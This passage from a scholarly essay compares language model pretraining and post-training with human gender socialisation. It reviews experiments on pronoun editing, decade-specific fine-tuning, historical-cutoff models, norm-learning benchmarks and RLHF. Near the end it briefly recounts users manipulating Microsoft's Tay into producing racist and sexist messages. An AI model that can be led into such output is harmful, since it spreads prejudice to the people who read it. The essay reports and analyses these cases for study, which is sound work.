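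The software changed pronouns in any document that mentioned the job, without checking whom they referred to. In an article about a developer and her landlord, the landlord would become "she" as well. The edits weakened the stereotype even though they expressed nobody's opinion of women developers and must have made many of the documents confusing to read. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model takes up norms as Berger and Luckmann's child does, by adopting the attitudes of people it is attached to. It fits better with the idea that a model learns from which words occur together. The team did not vary the speaker, so the experiment doesn't rule out that who is speaking also matters.

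### Why the pronouns are only part of the cause

Nadkarni and colleagues treat a feature of the text as a cause if changing it changes the model's behaviour. A behaviour can have several causes under this definition, and they say there are others that their edits did not target.

The clearest evidence comes from a parallel experiment on facts. The researchers took facts that a model had just learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, and removed documents mentioning both terms (here, Paris and France) from the most recent stretch of text. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The learning stopped completely only when the researchers removed documents that mentioned either term. This meant replacing 17 to 44 per cent of all the documents, compared with at most 5 per cent when removing those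 that mentioned both.

The model may have learned the rest from earlier text, from similar terms, or by connecting facts across several documents. It could learn a stereotype in similar ways. For example, a model might link developers with men because it had read about male engineers, or because documents about developers often mention their wives. Swapping pronouns would not remove either kind of evidence.

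Nadkarni and colleagues also edited only a short stretch near the start of pretraining, to save computing power, and they warn that this limits what the results can show about a finished model. In ordinary training, the model would then be trained on a vast amount of unedited text, which might restore the stereotype.

These experiments also measured which jobs a model associates with each gender, not whether it ranks men above women. A model could learn that developers are often women and still write stories in which men make the decisions.

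### Extra training on the novels of one decade

Swapping pronouns changes one feature of the text, whereas children who grow up in different periods encounter different jobs, manners, jokes and punishments together. Books from different decades come closer to capturing these combined differences.

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 novels from American bestseller lists between 1950 and 2019. They fine-tuned separate versions of Llama 3, Mixtral and Gemini on each decade's novels. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model a relatively small amount of further training. They then collected 50 completions from each version for sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", and used GPT-4 to classify them.

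The table shows the results for Llama 3. The remaining answers described a non-binary person or gave no clear gender.

| Decade of the novels | CEO is a woman | CEO is a man |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 60% |
| 1960s | 4% | 50% |
| 1970s | 8% | 62% |
| 1980s | 4% | 62% |
| 1990s | 12% | 36% |
| 2000s | 12% | 36% |
| 2010s | 22% | 42% |

Women's share rose from 8 to 22 per cent, which fits the growing number of women running companies. But with 50 answers per decade, that is an increase from four women to eleven, all of it after the 1980s. The team links the jump in the 1990s to the feminism of that decade, though it accepts that its data can't show that feminism caused it.

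It is also unclear how much of this came from the novels. Madhusudan and colleagues tried to use word embeddings to measure the gender associations of "CEO" directly in the 1950s novels, but the term did not occur in them. They count it as an advantage of their method that a fine-tuned model can still produce an answer. The model may have generalised from the bosses and executives in the novels, or it may have drawn on what it had learned about CEOs before fine-tuning, from modern text and, in the case of Llama and Mixtral, from post-training.

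The answers about race give another reason for doubt. When the team asked Llama about a mathematician, the 1950s version described a Black person in 28 per cent of answers and the 2010s version in 6 per cent. Madhusudan and colleagues see this as a sign that recent fiction leaves out Black scientists. That may explain the later figure, but American bestsellers of the 1950s, mostly by white authors, seem unlikely to have contained many Black mathematicians. The 2010s version also mentioned race less often, describing the mathematician as white, Asian or Black in 24 per cent of answers, down from 50 per cent in the 1950s version.

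Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the novels must be the main source of the biases because three models from different companies ended up with similar ones. After fine-tuning, 69 to 73 per cent of each model's nurses were women. This similarity is weak evidence, because all three models had probably already learned to associate nurses with women. The names and places in Llama's answers are better evidence that the models learned something from the novels. Before fine-tuning, fewer than 1 per cent of them also appeared in the 1950s novels, and afterwards 23 per cent did.

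*When More Data Is Not Enough* describes a similar experiment with BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. The study continued BERT's pretraining on English text from each decade between the 1910s and the 2010s. It then compared the resulting models with surveys of attitudes to gender and with the proportions of women and men in different jobs.

Text from a given decade did not always best match a survey from the same decade, which suggests that models do not simply absorb the attitudes of their decade. Adding more decades of text did not steadily improve the match either, and the models seemed to lag behind major historical events. The study concludes that language preserves older ideas about gender and is slow to reflect social change. This is plausible because people in the 1950s, for example, were still reading and imitating older books.

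For jobs, the study compared the models with employment figures from the 1950s, 1970s and 1990s, and the match varied across the models in almost the same way for each decade. The study attributes this to a stable division of labour that text keeps reflecting. Another possible explanation is that the extra training only slightly changed what BERT had already learned about jobs from a large amount of modern text.

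### Why extra training is not a different upbringing

Fine-tuning resembles what Berger and Luckmann call secondary socialisation. An adult who spends a year reading novels from the 1950s may pick up their slang and their assumptions about secretaries, but still knows how later generations saw those assumptions.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested how much of the present remains in a model after it is trained on old text. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, on passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program that estimates the date of a text placed the model's writing in about the right period. The researchers also showed expert readers four answers to the same question and asked which came from a real book of the time. The readers chose the real passage 56 per cent of the time and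 the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent of the time. Had they been unable to tell the two apart, they would have chosen each about equally often.

In an earlier attempt, experts judged one passage at a time and found it hard to decide whether its attitudes fitted the period. They were unsure, for example, how ethnocentric a passage had to be to seem plausible for 1914. Researchers who test old norms face the same problem, because a modern reader's idea of how sexist people were in 1914 may be a stereotype.

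The alternative is to pretrain a model from scratch on old text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens did this with GPT-1914, which had 774 million weights and was trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. They put the cost of training at $1,440. The model's writing closely matched the style of the period but was less coherent than that of a modern model.

### Models that have read only old text

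Several teams have since built larger models of this kind. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, about 98 per cent of it from books in Harvard's libraries. Ranke-4B, from economic historians in Zurich and Cologne, is a family of models with 80 billion tokens of training text and cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. Talkie-1930 is larger, with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens of English from before 1930.

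The main tests of TypewriterLM measure its knowledge and abilities, and none of them shows how it ranks women and men. Luo and colleagues gave it descriptions of 2,344 historical events and measured how probable it rated each description. It rated events after 1913 as less probable, as expected if the cutoff worked. They also tested whether it could recall events, answer school science questions, choose sensible endings to everyday situations and follow instructions.

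The tests did reveal some leaks. TypewriterLM produced information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which passed more than 50 years after the model's cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced this to library catalogues, which may date every volume of a long-running journal by the year the journal began. They warn that modern social values could have leaked in too, and that their tests would not detect this. If a model with a 1913 cutoff argued for women's equality, researchers would have to find out whether the argument came from a suffragist of the time or from a misdated journal.

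The builders of such models expect them to have old attitudes. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, says that models like their Ranke-4B reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of a period more reliably, but it gives no measurements. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, warns users that the model reproduces its sources' offensive views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. Both statements are plausible, but neither shows how strong the views are or how often they appear.

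*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports that two of its Polish models, trained on text from before 1918, both continued the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" as a hostile newspaper column. The smaller model described a Jewish tavern-keeper as spreading drunkenness and unfit for communal office. The larger one imitated a population report and invented contradictory figures.

The tavern-keeper passage comes closer to expressing a hierarchy than a link between a job and a pronoun does, because it concerns who may hold power. But the prompt named the subject, in a phrase that hostile writers of the period used. When the researchers gave the larger model a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", it produced a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. The example shows that these models can reproduce the prejudice when a prompt leads them to it, but not whether they would rank Jews below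 Christians in a story about something else.

### Asking a model from 1930 about married women's work

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) put 12 moral questions to Talkie-1930. They took the questions from old Gallup polls and a long-running American survey, and turned each into a sentence for the model to complete. One, which Gallup first asked in 1936, concerns a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support her. The model had to judge this and give a reason.

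The experiment measured people's views. The researchers assigned 240 people to either Talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern model, and asked them to predict its answers. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people a hundred years ago had valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5.

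Something about the old model evidently lowered people's opinion of the past. Its views on working wives may have contributed, but we can't tell from the ratings, because they covered morality in general and participants knew which kind of model they had. The researchers also selected one answer to each question in advance, partly because people could plausibly guess it, so the answers were not a fair sample of the model's opinions. Yakura and colleagues add that no such experiment can establish what people in 1930 believed, partly because only some of what they wrote survives.

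Unlike most historical models, Talkie has a counterpart that its makers trained with the same design and amount of computation, but on modern web text. Comparing the two is the closest this field has to a controlled test of how the training text affects what a model learns.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Chronologic*. They wrote 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, with answers from 187 texts of the period. Many questions ask for a particular person's point of view. One asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian would have answered in 1922. The historian's real answer credits Indians, while one of the wrong answers comes from a colonial government commission that credited Macaulay.

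The researchers counted a model as correct when it gave the real answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. On questions that call for a passage from a particular social or literary setting, Talkie-1930 was correct 25 per cent of the time and its modern twin 14 per cent. On questions about filling a gap in an old text, the figures were 40 and 18 per cent. The models share a design, so the difference must come largely from their training text.

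This is good evidence that training on different text produces a different model, and that the difference includes social perspective to some extent. But some of the wrong answers were wrong only in style, so a model could score well by recognising old-fashioned prose. Choosing the answer that fits a nationalist historian also shows only that a model can tell two viewpoints apart, not that it favours either when the prompt doesn't specify a speaker.

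### Testing whether a model learns a ranking

A fuller test could start with Talkie-1930 and its modern twin, using the base models to exclude the effects of post-training. Researchers would write openings that don't mention women's place in society, such as the start of a committee meeting, a family's discussion of money or the appointment of a new head teacher. They would fix the openings in advance, collect hundreds of continuations of each and include all of them in the analysis. They would mainly measure who gives orders, whose advice the others follow and who controls the money.

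Some of the openings should use old-fashioned language and others modern language. If the modern twin put men in charge whenever the prose sounded old, a difference between the models on old-fashioned openings alone could reflect how well each imitates a period. If Talkie put men in charge more often than the twin with both kinds of opening, the old text would have given it a more general expectation that men are in charge. Researchers could also compare Talkie's answers on married women's work with the answers Gallup collected in 1936.

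Such a test could show that text causes a model to learn a ranking, but not which texts were responsible, because a corpus from before 1930 differs from the modern web in so many ways and itself contains both suffragist pamphlets and advice to wives. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens suggest a narrower test, which is to train models with and without the work of a particular group of writers. Their example is the New Woman novels, late nineteenth-century fiction about independent women, which may have changed attitudes to marriage. If a model trained without these novels portrayed wives as more obedient, that would show that the novels can affect what a model learns. Their effect on Victorian readers could still have been different, because those readers also had to consider their husbands, incomes and neighbours.

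Even a clear result would fit a purely statistical account as well as a socialisation account. To separate the two, researchers would need to keep the same number of statements about women and change something that should matter only to a socialised learner. They could attribute the same remarks about women's incapacity to a respected judge in one corpus and to a known fool in another, and see how models trained on each corpus continue a story that mentions neither speaker.

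A sharper test would vary approval and disapproval. Suppose researchers trained two models on the same corpus, each with ten thousand added stories in which a woman interrupts a meeting. In one set of stories her colleagues thank her, and in the other they tell her to wait her turn. A girl who heard the second set might well learn to keep quiet. A model that only matched frequencies would learn from either set that women often interrupt, so the two models' own stories would differ mainly in what happened after the interruption. If women interrupted less often in stories by the model trained on the rebukes, the disapproval itself would have had an effect.

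A sceptic could reply that other texts in the corpus already link such rebukes with places where women seldom speak, so the model had merely recognised a familiar setting. Researchers could address this objection by inventing a group of people and a custom that appear nowhere in the model's earlier training data.

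## What does human socialisation involve that pretraining lacks?

A girl who keeps quiet in class and a base model that writes "the girl kept quiet" have both learned something about how people expect girls to behave. The girl learned it from people who knew her and reacted to what she did, whereas the model learned it as software adjusted its weights to improve its predictions of text.

| | A child | A base model in pretraining |
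|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Mostly speech, from a small circle of people, about things happening around the child | Writing by a vast number of strangers |
| Imitation | Copies some people and actions and ignores others | Moves towards every passage in the corpus |
| Sanction | People approve or disapprove of what the child did | The loss penalises a poor guess at the next token, whatever the passage is about |
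| Social position | One sex, family, class and place, which other people treat as the child's own | None of its own, but it learns to continue text from many positions |
| Stake in belonging | Needs food, affection and company from the people who uphold the norms | Has nothing to gain or lose |
| Bodily practice | Learns how to sit, dress and walk | Has only descriptions of bodies |
| Order of learning | Family first, then school and work | Usually reads documents in shuffled order |
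| Power to resist | Can refuse, pretend or find other company | Cannot decline a passage or an adjustment |

Several of these differences limit what a model can learn about a gender hierarchy. Others mean only that the model itself holds no position in the hierarchy, which matters less for explaining how the hierarchy gets into its output.

Imitation is one difference that limits the comparison between socialisation and pretraining. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reading the Room* that children copy a pointless action when they take it for a norm, and copy it less when it has a drawback or some other explanation. Pretraining has no such filter, and adjusts the weights to predict a wedding speech and a spam email in the same way.

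Finished models also have trouble telling a norm from a habit. Wynn and colleagues introduced a small language model to a group of other models discussing exam questions. The group had a hidden rule, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because", and answered "No response" when the newcomer broke it. In some trials the group also had quirks that nobody enforced, such as using the word "velmish". Newcomers copied the quirks along with the rule, even when the researchers penalised unnecessary copying. Helper software that tracked the sanctions reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

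### Disapproval and the training loss

Suppose a girl interrupts her uncle at dinner and her mother glares at her. The mother is reacting to the girl's conduct because it breaks a norm about how girls should behave. In pretraining, the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next word, so it depends on neither conduct nor norms.

Suppose a passage begins "A woman who interrupts a man is", and a model gives "rude" a probability of 0.20 and "right" 0.02. If the passage continues with "rude", the penalty is −log 0.20, or 1.61. If it continues with "right", the penalty is −log 0.02, or 3.91. The feminist sentence gets the larger penalty only because the model gave it a lower probability. For a model trained on feminist essays, the sexist sentence might get the larger penalty.

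The software then raises the probability of whichever word the passage contains, and it pushes harder when the word is more surprising. The push on the word's score, which the model converts to a probability, is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the word. That quantity is 0.80 for "rude" and 0.98 for "right". Training on a sentence that breaks a norm therefore makes the model more likely to produce sentences like it, whereas other people's disapproval makes a woman who breaks a norm less likely to do it again.

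During pretraining, the model's guess also has no effect on the text that follows, and nobody reacts to it. If its best guess is "rude" and the passage has "right", the software records the error and continues from "right". By contrast, the girl's interruption at dinner changes the conversation, and she finds out how her family takes it.

### What reading about a sanction can teach

A defender of the comparison can reply that text is full of sanctions, since novels, advice columns and court reports describe people praising, mocking and punishing one another. Children also learn from seeing other people punished. A boy who watches his classmates laugh at another boy for carrying a pink bag can learn the norm without being laughed at himself.

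Reading can teach which acts meet with disapproval, who disapproves, how strongly, and when people make exceptions. Models seem to learn this well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared models with individual people on the same everyday situations and found that the models made smaller errors than nearly every person.

But the boy in the playground learns a rule about boys and pink bags, and he also learns that his classmates could laugh at him next. A base model can learn the rule and learn to describe the boy's fear, but the rule doesn't apply to it.

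Reading also gives little practice in noticing sanctions. Wynn and colleagues point out that people often punish one another with silence, avoidance or exclusion, without saying which rule someone broke. A novelist usually explains the silence, so the reader gets a clearer lesson than someone who is given the silent treatment and has to work out what went wrong.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether models can work out a hidden social rule. A model controlled a newcomer in simulated places such as a café or a clothes shop, among scripted characters who followed an arbitrary rule. The rule might ban people from part of the floor or require them to queue in a zigzag. A red X, visible to everyone, appeared on anyone who broke it. After 200 steps, the model had to act on its written conclusion about the rule in new episodes where the shortest route always broke the rule.

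The best model completed its task without breaking the rule in 55.3 per cent of episodes. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after receiving a red X themselves, but they learned little from other characters' red Xs or good conduct. Extra training on the task helped somewhat, but it hardly improved their ability to learn from others.

This weakens the reply, because reading about sanctions means learning from what happened to other people. But it isn't direct evidence about pretraining, because Li and colleagues tested finished models, which had a short time to learn a rule that nobody had written about. A corpus, by contrast, may contain millions of accounts of people telling women to be quiet. Models can therefore learn familiar gender norms from text and still be poor at picking up an unfamiliar norm by watching, a skill children depend on.

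Knowing a norm is also different from acting on it. In *NormAct* (2026), three planning systems built on models that handle images and text often achieved an ordinary goal while breaking an unstated norm. Giving the systems general norms helped less than describing the relevant features of the scene, which a well-socialised person would notice without being told.

### One position or all of them

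A child grows up as a particular person. Other people treat her as a girl, as her parents' daughter and as a member of a certain class, and they expect her to act accordingly. A base model, by contrast, will continue a bishop's sermon as a bishop and a suffragette's diary as a suffragette. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) describes language models as models of varieties of language, such as the English of a particular group or setting. A corpus contains many varieties, and pretraining rewards a model for learning all of them.

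In Millett's account, boys learn to command and girls learn to defer. A base model learns both roles, so it can write the husband giving an order or the wife receiving it. It can also learn a norm without being one of the people the norm applies to, unlike the child in Berger and Luckmann's soup example.

Children also know other people's parts, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. A girl playing house can convincingly imitate her father giving orders, but she doesn't give orders at dinner because her family wouldn't put up with it. Her position depends more on which part other people will let her play than on what she knows. A base model's lack of a position therefore doesn't stop it from learning the hierarchy in detail, but it does mean that nobody holds the model to one part.

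### Bodies, belonging and refusal

Bourdieu thought that much of the gender hierarchy lasts as bodily habit, which a text predictor would be unable to learn. But bodies may matter less than this if Collins is right that people can become fluent in a group's ways through talk alone, without doing what the group does. Collins is not a physicist, but he twice passed as an expert on gravitational waves when questioned in writing or speech by people who knew the field. He adds that people with severe physical disabilities still become fluent members of society.

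If Collins is right, a model's lack of conversation is a more serious gap than its lack of a body. But his tests measured what people can say, which is a better test of whether they have learned physics than of whether they have learned a posture. A woman may still take up less room on a bench than the man beside her even if she can explain exactly why she does it.

Sanctions have force when the person sanctioned needs to belong, as a child needs the people who disapprove of it. Wynn and colleagues built a crude equivalent for models, in which a newcomer that broke the rule lost access to reasoning that would have improved its answers. Pretraining has no such sanction, and a model reduces its loss as much by predicting an insult as by predicting a compliment. Castelle notes that models also don't update their weights with every interaction, so an awkward conversation doesn't change a finished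 model's weights.

People can reject what they are taught. A teenager who hates a sermon on wifely obedience may leave more opposed to obedience than before, and look for friends and books that agree with her. A base model cannot react against the sermon, because training on it always makes similar sermons more probable. The model also does not choose its next training text. It can learn to write an excellent speech against obedience, but that speech does not affect the rest of its training.

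### Missing the first lessons

Collins denies that learning from the internet is socialisation, mainly because models skip the first stage. In his scheme, children first learn to speak and acquire their first moral concepts in the family, then learn written language at school. A model starts with written language, partway through the second stage.

Collins speculates that this first stage of socialisation teaches the idea of truth. A parent calls a rattle a rattle every time. If the parent called it a rattle one day and a dog the next, the child could learn neither the word nor the idea that some answers are right. Collins thinks that moral understanding builds on this stability, which a family provides by keeping most of the world out. A model left to itself would take in every opinion on the internet, with no guide to which ones to trust.

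The same argument applies to values. Some families teach values that most of their society rejects, but in a fairly stable society few outsiders reinforce them, so they remain marginal. Online, people with marginal views can attract followers and make money. Collins writes that core values and outliers "all look the same on the internet", except perhaps in how common they are, which may not match their standing in society.

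In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 100 men think that women should not have jobs, and each posts about it 200 times a year. The other 9,900 people disagree and post about it once a year each. The 100 men make up 1 per cent of the town but write 67 per cent of the posts. A learner that judged the town's values by counting posts would wrongly conclude that most people there think women should not have jobs.

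*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) suggests a possible reply, which is that next-token prediction smooths over outliers and reinforces dominant patterns. But much of this smoothing can come from programs that favour likely words, as in the pharmacist example. Smoothing would also make matters worse in this town, because the hundred men's view dominates the posts.

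A better reply is that text contains evidence of how people regard a view, as well as how often they express it. Neighbours call the hundred men cranks, newspapers print polls, and employers write job advertisements that assume women work. A model has to learn these patterns too to predict such text well. Models' success at predicting everyday norms suggests that they can often work out what most people think, even if they would do worse on views that people rarely comment on.

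Collins also rejects the objection that models go wrong because they lack consciousness rather than an upbringing. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and has the whole internet but no family. The child is conscious, but Collins expects it to form no stable picture of the world, because nobody guides its reading. On his view, then, making a model conscious would not make up for the missing first stage.

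Nobody can check what would happen to such a child, and the example assumes that only a small, trusted group can provide stability. Yet models learn stable usage from strangers. Collins says that they write fluent English because nearly all the writers in their training data are fluent. By the same reasoning, they should readily learn any gender norm that nearly all writers take for granted. People who disagree about feminism may still all write "she" for an unnamed nurse. His argument is therefore more persuasive for contested values than for the unspoken assumptions that help a hierarchy last.

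Collins treats early upbringing as the source of a moral compass, whereas Millett sees it as where children learn that men rank above women. A society's core values may include this hierarchy, and the people who oppose it may be among the outliers. In 1913, a learner that gave suffragist pamphlets as much weight as parental advice would have understood British society poorly, but it might also have been less attached to the hierarchy than most children were.

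The evidence on the order of learning supports Collins in one respect. In the Pythia experiment, training on late text reversed a stereotype that the model had learned from earlier text, so the experiment gives no evidence that early text provides a model with the kind of foundation that a family gives a child.

Collins thinks the gap could close. He suggests that a machine able to understand speech and recognise objects might grow up in a family, much as researchers once tried to raise apes with human language.

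### What people learn by talking

Collins and Thorne extend the argument to knowledge that people share in conversation. Collins once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper by a physics professor that challenged their methods. They chose to ignore it, partly because of its style, its obscure journal and its author's slight record. Physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking with colleagues. Collins and Thorne argue that models have no access to this talk and can imitate the experts' judgement only once somebody has written it down.

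Gender hierarchies depend on similar judgements, such as whose suggestions to take up. The minutes of a meeting seldom record that everyone ignored a woman's idea, but people write about such meetings afterwards in memoirs, complaints and research. Far more people write about gender than about detecting gravitational waves. The argument therefore applies best to norms that are new or local.

Collins and Thorne tested models on something new by altering the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times in three, so a contestant who wants a goat should keep the first box. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models they tried advised the contestant to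 switch. The ten people whose answers they analysed all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat for its milk and meat.

The comparison was slightly uneven. Collins and Thorne discarded four of the 14 human replies, two of them because they were only a yes or no, but kept all the models' answers. A student given the question in a maths exam might also assume that the contestant wanted the car.

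They add two examples from Nikhil Anand in which GPT-4o seems to have answered a famous puzzle instead of the question it was asked. It gave a cat a 50 per cent chance of being alive, although the cat was dead when it went into the box. It also proposed a complicated series of crossings for a farmer who only had to row one goat across a river.

The models in these tests are now out of date, so the examples are poor evidence about what models can do in late 2026. Repeating the puzzles on newer models would not reliably show what they can do either. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would soon get the apocalypse question right, because discussion of their paper would put the answer into the written record. A fairer test needs problems that nobody has discussed.

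Li and colleagues tested models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on NormGym, whose invented rules come close to posing questions beyond the written corpus. Success in 55.3 per cent of episodes counts against Collins and Thorne's statement that models fail as soon as they meet a new kind of question of this sort. The many failures fit a weaker claim, that models are less reliable at learning what people usually pick up from one another in person.

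Collins and Thorne also suggest that, as models get better at handling speech, researchers could expose them to different social groups in a planned order to run experiments on socialisation that would be unethical with children.

### Machine habitus

The sociologist Massimo Airoldi requires much less of a socialised learner. His book *Machine Habitus* (2022) adapts Bourdieu's term for lasting dispositions to machine learning. Rödl, who reviewed the book, quotes his definition of machine habitus as the "cultural dispositions and propensities encoded in a machine learning system" through socialisation by data. Airoldi accepts that machines have no consciousness or meaningful understanding of reality, but argues that they still help to reproduce society because people's habits and prejudices shape the data and the results then affect other people.

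Airoldi compares a system's design to a person's genes, its training on general data to primary socialisation, and its later adjustment to individual users to secondary socialisation. The comparison suits a music service well. The service learns from millions of listeners which songs go together, then adapts to one listener who keeps skipping jazz. A skip is a response to something the system did, so it is closer to a sanction than anything in pretraining is. A base model has been designed and trained on general data, but it has not been adjusted to individual users.

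"Habitus" risks becoming a grander name for a statistical pattern. Bourdieu's definition, which Silva quotes in another review, offers a way to avoid this. It describes dispositions as durable and transposable, meaning that they last and carry over from one area of life to another. If a model had a gender habitus in this sense, it should put men in charge in stories about families, money and medicine as well as offices, and should keep doing so when the prompt changes.

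Rama and Airoldi looked for a habitus based on class. They conducted 39 interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika, asking the chatbots to play people from six occupational groups: highly skilled professionals, blue-collar workers, humanities professors, construction workers, computer scientists and hairdressers. The characters' tastes and lifestyles varied systematically with class, which Rama and Airoldi attribute partly to how companies designed the chatbots.

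The interviews suggest that chatbots have learned which tastes people associate with which class, but they don't show that a chatbot has a class of its own. A professor would find it hard to pass as a builder, partly because of her habitus, whereas the same chatbot played both roles. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) similarly describes cultural patterns in models' output as regularities that arise from training and use rather than from internalised beliefs or stable mental schemas.

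The chatbots may instead portray builders as an outsider would. Echániz Jiménez argues that training text reflects dominant cultural and economic norms because so much of it is "legitimate" writing. Collins, by contrast, thinks the internet contains every possible opinion in no order. Researchers could test for an outsider's view by asking real builders about their tastes and asking professors to guess the builders' answers. If the chatbots' portrayals were closer to the professors' guesses than to the builders' own answers, the models would have picked up a view from a particular social position. The same test would work for gender, using women's accounts of themselves and men's guesses about them.

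Silva complains that Airoldi spends little time on a common criticism of Bourdieu, that habitus leaves people almost no room to change. The criticism loses its force when habitus is used to describe a base model, because the model's weights do stay fixed once training ends. But its output is much more flexible, and a few words in the prompt can switch it from writing as a bishop to writing as a suffragette.

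### Models as cultural technology

A more basic objection to treating a model like a child is that a large model is not an agent at all, as Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. If they are right, a model cannot be socialised.

In their account, agents perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Large models belong with writing, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use what other people know. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know while leaving out most of the detail, and a model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants. We tend to imagine a person behind the answer because, as they point out, people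 have long used invented characters to pass on information.

This view can account for hierarchy. Its proponents note that the categories used by markets and bureaucracies often contain oppressive assumptions. A tax form with one box for the head of the household and another for "wife" can help pass a gender hierarchy from one generation to the next, even though the form was never socialised.

Comparing a base model to a library or a tax form works in many ways, since none of them has a body, a family or anything to lose. The comparison is less helpful for predicting what a model will write about a job that didn't exist when developers collected its training text, because a model, unlike a tax form, can extend its categories to new cases. Airoldi at least draws attention to this ability by talking of dispositions, even if the dispositions are only statistical.

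The view also fits some newer systems less well than it fits base models. Solaroli and Garzonio (2026), in *A Sociological Eye on AI*, report that sociologists increasingly ask how AI changes the division of action between people and machines, and less whether it has agency as a person does. Castelle notes that developers now build "agents" on top of language models, both for simulations and for everyday business use. In NormGym, such an agent enters a simulated café as a newcomer, pursues a goal, receives a penalty when it breaks a rule, and rewrites its notes about what the others will accept. Its weights stay the same, and nobody in the café has raised it. But it does get a response to its own conduct, which a base model never gets during pretraining.

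## Does post-training supply the missing social feedback?

Nobody reacts to what a model writes during pretraining, but people judge its answers in post-training. Their judgments look much more like the social feedback a child gets from a mother's glare at the dinner table, and Collins therefore describes models as "retrospectively socialised".

### How feedback changes a base model

*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps of post-training. Developers begin with instruction tuning, training the base model on many examples of a request followed by a good answer. Training still rewards the model for predicting the text, so this step is much like pretraining on a small, carefully chosen corpus. Some examples pair an offensive request with a polite refusal.

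Next, the model writes several answers to the same request, and an evaluator, usually a person, chooses the best. In the method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. They fit the scores so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that scores 2 points more should win 88 per cent of the time. The software then adjusts the language model to write answers with high scores, and a penalty discourages it from moving too far from where it started. If this worked perfectly, the new probability of each answer would be

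p_new ∝ p_old × e^(r/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose someone asks a model whether women should run companies, and the model is four times as likely to give a contemptuous answer as a respectful one. If the respectful answer scores 3 points more and β is 1, feedback multiplies the odds of the respectful answer by about 20. The model is then about five times as likely to give the respectful answer as the contemptuous one.

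However, the formula still includes the old probabilities, so if evaluators have no preference between two answers, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Evaluators who object to insults but don't care whether the nurse in a story is "he" or "she" would leave the link between nurses and women unchanged. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because the same weights produce every answer and correcting one can affect others.

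### How close this is to a sanction

Unlike pretraining, preference feedback resembles a sanction in two ways. It responds to the model's own output, and it makes answers that break the norm less likely. Instruction tuning is closer to teaching by example.

A child can anticipate a scolding, decide that the rule is silly and follow it only while a parent is watching. A model has no such choice, because training changes its dispositions directly. The usual test of internalisation is to remove the sanctions, but this is too easy for a finished model. Its weights no longer change, so it will behave the same way whether or not anyone is scoring it. A more informative test is whether the new behaviour extends to situations that the evaluators never considered.

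The people giving the feedback also have an unusual relationship to the learner. Mike Zajko examined documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for *Autocompleting inequality*. Companies recruit many evaluators through online work platforms or specialised firms, often in English-speaking countries of the Global South. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, ran to 16 pages but didn't cover every case the evaluators met. Managers at one outsourcing firm urged workers to think about what the client might want.

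The evaluators face sanctions themselves, since those whose judgements don't match the employer's expectations may lose the work. A model could therefore learn a norm from someone who privately rejects it. This can happen in families too, as when a mother who resents housework still teaches it to her daughter because she fears what the neighbours will say.

Zajko calls this process social ordering, because it determines which inequalities a chatbot reproduces and which it avoids. He argues that commercial interests matter most. Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to produce racist and sexist messages, and "safety" in company documents often means protecting the company from such scandals. The companies require models to treat individuals equally, especially across gender and race, but not to oppose systems of domination. They give little attention to economic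 class, which their customers may regard as a fair basis for treating people differently.

Some of Zajko's examples suggest that companies respond to complaints from any direction. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people for half of 2024, after it drew racially diverse Nazis. OpenAI had announced a method for making its pictures more diverse, but when Zajko requested a portrait of a veterinarian 40 times in August 2024, nearly all the results looked like the white veterinarians it had produced before the change.

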